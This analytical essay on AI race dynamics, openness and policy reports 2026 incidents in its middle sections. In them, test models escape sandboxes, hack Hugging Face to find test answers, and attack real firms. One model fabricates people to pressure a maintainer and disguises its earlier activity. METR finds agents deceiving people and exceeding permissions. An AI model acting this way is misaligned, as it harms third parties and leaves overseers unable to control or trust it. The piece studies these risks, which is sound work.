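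A few months is little time to secure the world, and it is near or below the bottom of the range Karnofsky assumed for Magma. Bostrom gives the example of a developer that needs six more months of safety work after its system is otherwise complete. With a four-month lead, it would lose first place before finishing that work. The Decoder, in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, reports AISI's warning that the shorter cyber lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

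A lead of the same number of months could matter far more later on, if AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's 18-month takeoff period, half of the progress comes in about the last three months. A rival following the same path four months behind would be only 41 percent of the way when the leader finished, and one seven months behind would be 25 percent of the way. The leader would then have a much more capable system than its rival, but still only four or seven months to use it before the rival caught up.

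### More deployers as costs fall

The number of possible deployers also depends on cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls. Cottier and colleagues estimate that it falls 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the performance level. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another. A task that costs $1 million today would cost $10,000 in two years if the price fell 10-fold a year, but almost $100,000 if it fell 3.2-fold a year.

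These are costs of running a model, not of developing one, and they mainly affect people who use someone else's system. The five-deployer calculation must be applied to these users with care, because a thousand copies of one model share its flaws and so do not give a thousand independent chances of misalignment. Misuse is closer to independent, since each user decides what to do with the model and whether to remove its safeguards. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) confirms that safeguards can be removed. Even a one-in-10,000 risk per user becomes a 63 percent risk across 10,000 independent users.

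Safety also shows little sign of spreading as fast as capability. The Next Web made this point about open-weight developers in a headline. If the same is true of transformative systems, the row in the earlier table where risk halves with each new deployer is too optimistic.

### What openness does to a lead

Developers can shorten the lag deliberately by publishing their work. Bostrom expects this to tighten the race. If everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come from computing power and data, so more developers end up near the frontier. A leader then can't pause, or accept a slower but safer system, without losing the lead.

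A larger pool of teams is also more likely to include one that will go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each team has a one in ten chance of being that careless, the probability that at least one will be is 27 percent with three teams and 88 percent with twenty.

Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. Outside researchers can work on the safety of a system only if they have access to it, and they may be less biased than the people who built it. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will control the future. And if developers expect to share in the benefits even when a rival wins, they have less reason to hurry. Bostrom tentatively concludes that closer competition makes it harder to keep advanced AI under control, so sharing code and scientific results could increase the risk in the long term. Sharing safety techniques seems "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal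 too much else.

Results that developers publish long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread anyway, so a project could publish openly at first and stop later. But an openness policy that a developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits.

### Gan's case for publishing everything

Gan's result that full and immediate publication would slow labs to the pace they would keep under a common rule supports the opposite conclusion. The result follows because all the labs work from a single shared frontier, so progress depends on z, the average of their research shares. All the labs arrive on the same date, T(z), and each wins the prize with probability 1/N.

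Consider one lab that puts slightly more of its computing power into research.

- The average rises by only one Nth of the lab's increase, so the industry's hazard rises by one Nth of what it would if every lab did the same.
- Arrival comes forward by one Nth as much too. The lab's only gain is from discounting, at r for each month saved, because its rivals arrive earlier as well.

The Nths cancel, and the labs stop slowing down only when

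V(z) = r.

This is the condition for a common rule, so in the baseline the risk falls from 75 to 6 percent without a regulator. The condition sets only the average research share, which is 0.06 percent in the baseline, so one of three labs could put in 0.18 percent while the others put in nothing.

Labs that publish late or keep some research private can still get ahead, so they still have some incentive to race. In Gan's model, a lab six months ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if it has no lead. Foreign rivals can also read what the labs publish, a problem the model leaves out.

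The disagreement with Bostrom is mostly about private research. Gan's result holds only if nobody can get ahead, whereas Bostrom worries about a team that takes the shared findings, skips the safety work and finishes first. If a single final insight is enough to complete the system, even a small team could do this.

Publication also makes it harder to defend Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the labs reach a transformative system, because anyone who has read the findings could also deploy one. Suppose, as a rough test, that racing in secret leads to no further deployments, while publication leads to some by outsiders, each with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. In the baseline, it would take 26 such outsiders to cancel the benefit of the slower pace, but only five if the full-speed risk is 25 percent.

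The comparison is biased against publication, because secret races have runners-up too and outsiders using the same published design would not fail independently. But it also favors publication by assuming Gan's ideal case. If labs released findings late and kept some research private, they would slow down less, while outsiders would still get most of the findings. In Gan's model, publishing only safety findings would not slow the race, because labs speed up when conditions are safer. But it could lower the risk from each later deployment without giving more developers the means to build a system.

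## Where the danger arises in present AI development

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate a developer's accident rate from past catastrophes. But incidents from 2026 show where harm can start. A company trains a model, tests it, uses it internally and usually releases it, and once the weights exist, a thief could copy them. At each of these stages, the danger may come only from the race's winner, from any developer near the frontier, or from any serious contestant.

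### Training and testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that it never meant to release. To measure the most they could do, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. It had tried to isolate the test from the internet, but the models found a way out. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

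OpenAI later reported similar behaviour during training runs in May. It had also paused a different pre-release model after that model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models, with the developers' filters off and internet access deliberately on. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

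| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's staff had not told the model to deceive anyone, but they had also not told it to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules.

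Anthropic has disclosed four more incidents, all in hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
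- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026.

Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, since the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it put more of the blame on the models. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most re-runs.

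In each of these incidents, a tester had turned off the filters on a model that was good at hacking. None of them depended on anyone winning a race, and they hardly depended on the tester being in one, since AISI is a government body with no product to sell. Once its models hack well enough, a trailing developer can have such an accident as easily as the leader.

Testing can be more dangerous than release in one respect, because a tester may be running a stronger model with less protection. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a released model has many more users.

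### Internal use

The best evidence on internal use comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

METR examined what the companies' AI agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether an attempt would get past the safeguards. It measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. Agents could finish some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. To judge whether agents would attempt harm, METR collected real incidents, including cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations. It found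 that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions. The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and had gaps.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

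A small rogue deployment that the company can switch off is far from a catastrophe. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. The assessment is nine months old, which is a long time in this field. Its main conclusion covers the four companies together, so it can't show whether the leader's agents were more dangerous than a follower's.

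Tests before internal use may miss problems that appear only after long use. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour safety review before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use by staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites this as a reason to rely less on tests before deployment and more on monitoring models in use.

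This evidence counts against the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model in which a capability creates no danger until its developer deploys it, since companies already run internal models on real work with real permissions. A developer that is several months behind can give its agents as much access to its systems as the leader gives its own, with fewer people watching them.

### Theft, release and war

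The danger from theft depends on how capable the stolen model is. A thief gains little from a weak model, and some trailing developers give their weights away. Stealing a frontier model's weights would immediately put another, perhaps careless, group near the front of the race, whether or not the victim was going to win. There is little public evidence about such thefts. In May 2026, malware compromised two OpenAI employees' devices, according to VentureBeat, but this does not show that weights were stolen.

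After release, a model's danger depends on its abilities, safeguards and users, so even a developer in fifth place can release a model that helps someone attack a hospital. The winner's release matters most if only a system far more capable than today's could harm everyone. The incidents of 2026 can't test that idea because no such system exists yet. They show that models can cause harm before release, but the greatest danger could still come from the winner's release.

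A race between states could also end in war before anyone finishes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes this danger from losing control of the finished system and from being overtaken by a rival. A race may encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. AI capability is also harder to measure than a missile stockpile, so two states may each believe they would win a war. The accident rate in an every-contestant model could include this danger, but the danger would depend on both rivals, and neither could remove it just by working more carefully in its own laboratories.

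### The case that only the frontier matters

There is a good argument that these incidents are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The models were trying to solve the exercises they were given, and Anthropic found no sign of wider goals or of attempts to hide evidence in its cases. (In AISI's test, Mythos 5 did edit its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it.) Anthropic also scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as severe. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

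How often these incidents occur depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, the figure was one in twelve. Neither is an accident rate in the sense used in the race models, because these events were near misses at most and none harmed every developer.

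Developers' own ratings also support the calmer view. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research was very low. METR (2026) published an outside review of that argument in May. But a low rating for one kind of danger does not rule out trouble of another kind. The early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems the month before Anthropic's report, and the company did not find out until August or later. A lack of known incidents is therefore good evidence of safety only if the developer has searched for them thoroughly.

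If current frontier models are barely able to cause a catastrophe, weaker developers' models may not be able to at all. In the two-developer example, the trailing developer's exit lowered the risk from 7.9 to 3.2 percent when every developer's work was dangerous. But if the trailing developer's systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, its accident rate is zero, and its exit raises the risk from 2.8 to 3.2 percent because the leader has to work for longer on average. The exit lowers the risk only if the trailing developer's accident rate is above about 0.17 percent a year, one twelfth of the rate in the example.

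Models that are too weak to matter now may not stay that way. Models that anyone can download trail the frontier in hacking by roughly four to seven months, so by early 2027 one of them may match what Mythos 5 could do in July 2026. Whether that would be dangerous depends on how much defences improve in the meantime, just as danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on a rising safety threshold.

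A model's danger also depends on more than its capability. In a simulated hacking task that Anthropic built with no solution inside the rules, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models always stated correctly, before doing harm, that they were in a simulation. If the difference is real, a developer's training affects how dangerous a model is at a given level of capability, and a follower that copies the leader's abilities without its safety work could have a worse accident ratio than the leader.

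### Telling the views apart

The most direct test would be to repeat AISI's exercise, properly isolated this time, with models from leading and trailing developers. The July runs are suggestive but too few. If the five other models had misbehaved as often as Mythos 5, the chance of seeing no incident in their 44 runs would have been about one in 30,000. If they had misbehaved as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have been 28 percent. The runs therefore suggest that the five misbehave less often than Mythos 5, but not that they misbehave less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Lowering the 28 percent to 5 percent would take just over 100 runs in total, all without incident. These figures also assume that the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

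If such a test found that AI models six months behind the frontier did nothing serious, even when given every opportunity, a race model in which only the leader creates danger would be a reasonable approximation. If those AI models behaved as badly as the leader's and could do comparable damage, a race model in which every contestant creates danger would fit better.

METR's assessments could provide a second test if METR repeats them and reports on each company separately. At some point a trailing company's agents will be as capable as the leader's were in March 2026. If that company can detect and stop a rogue deployment at least as well as the leader could at that time, the danger stays at the frontier. If it can't, each company that catches up becomes another source of danger.

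The winner-only view would gain support if serious incidents disappeared from training, testing and internal use as models improved, and the remaining harm came from deployed systems. The incidents of 2026 suggest otherwise, but people have looked much harder at testing than at most other stages.

### Rules about release, internal use and speed

American policy has mostly focused on release. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for the government to review powerful models before they are released to the public. PPC Land reports that a draft allowed 90 days for the review and the signed version allows 30. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), describes the framework as continuing the Biden administration's approach, under which developers promised in 2023 to test their systems before public release.

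Reviewing a system before release makes sense if the danger begins when the developer deploys it. Such a review would not have covered the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plan to release it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July 2026, cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of what it is meant to address. It would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models on government orders. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, developers would have to report only a short list of serious events, and only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in happened during structured testing, so the developer would not have had to report it.

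California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, is one binding law that covers developers' internal use of their models. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from that use, and to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of that risk. It doesn't limit how they use the models or how fast they improve them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also covers AI development before release. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed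 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
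| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

### What audits can do about a race

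Gan applies the racing model to the accord and concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much computing power to put into capability research. The racing hurdle is therefore unchanged, and a lab still accepts another month of delay only if that lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

Audits could still lower the risk if they led labs to do more safety work. Gan represents this by raising the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety. The table shows the results. One column, calculated from Gan's equations, shows what would happen if the labs didn't react.

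| Safety share | Research share in the race | Risk if labs stayed at 50% research | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

At a 25 percent safety share, the labs lose about a quarter of the gain by speeding up. Labs in the model earn nothing from customers before they finish, so they put all their remaining computing power into research, which no real company would do.

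A reduction of 21 percentage points would be a very large achievement for a voluntary agreement. But the 25 percent is Gan's assumption, and the accord sets no minimum for safety work. An auditor could find that a company's controls work as described even if the company spends no more on safety than before. Gan's model also leaves out how well the audits work, and the companies don't have to publish the audit results.

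Better containment during tests is probably the most useful short-term result the accord could produce. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and isolating them properly need not take a fifth of a company's computing power. In Gan's terms, this would lower the hazard directly, though labs might respond by speeding up.

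The accord's text suggests that turning it into law may make sense in time. That would make the controls compulsory, but each lab would still set its own speed. The signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may also raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement among competitors on how fast to do research would probably raise more. For now, each company decides for itself whether to slow down, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run.

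How much the accord can achieve also depends on where the danger arises. If it comes only from the winner's finished system, and one of the six signatories wins, better controls at those companies could address all of it. If every serious contestant's work is dangerous, the accord covers only part of the problem, because developers outside it, including Chinese ones, can go on testing and using their models as they like.
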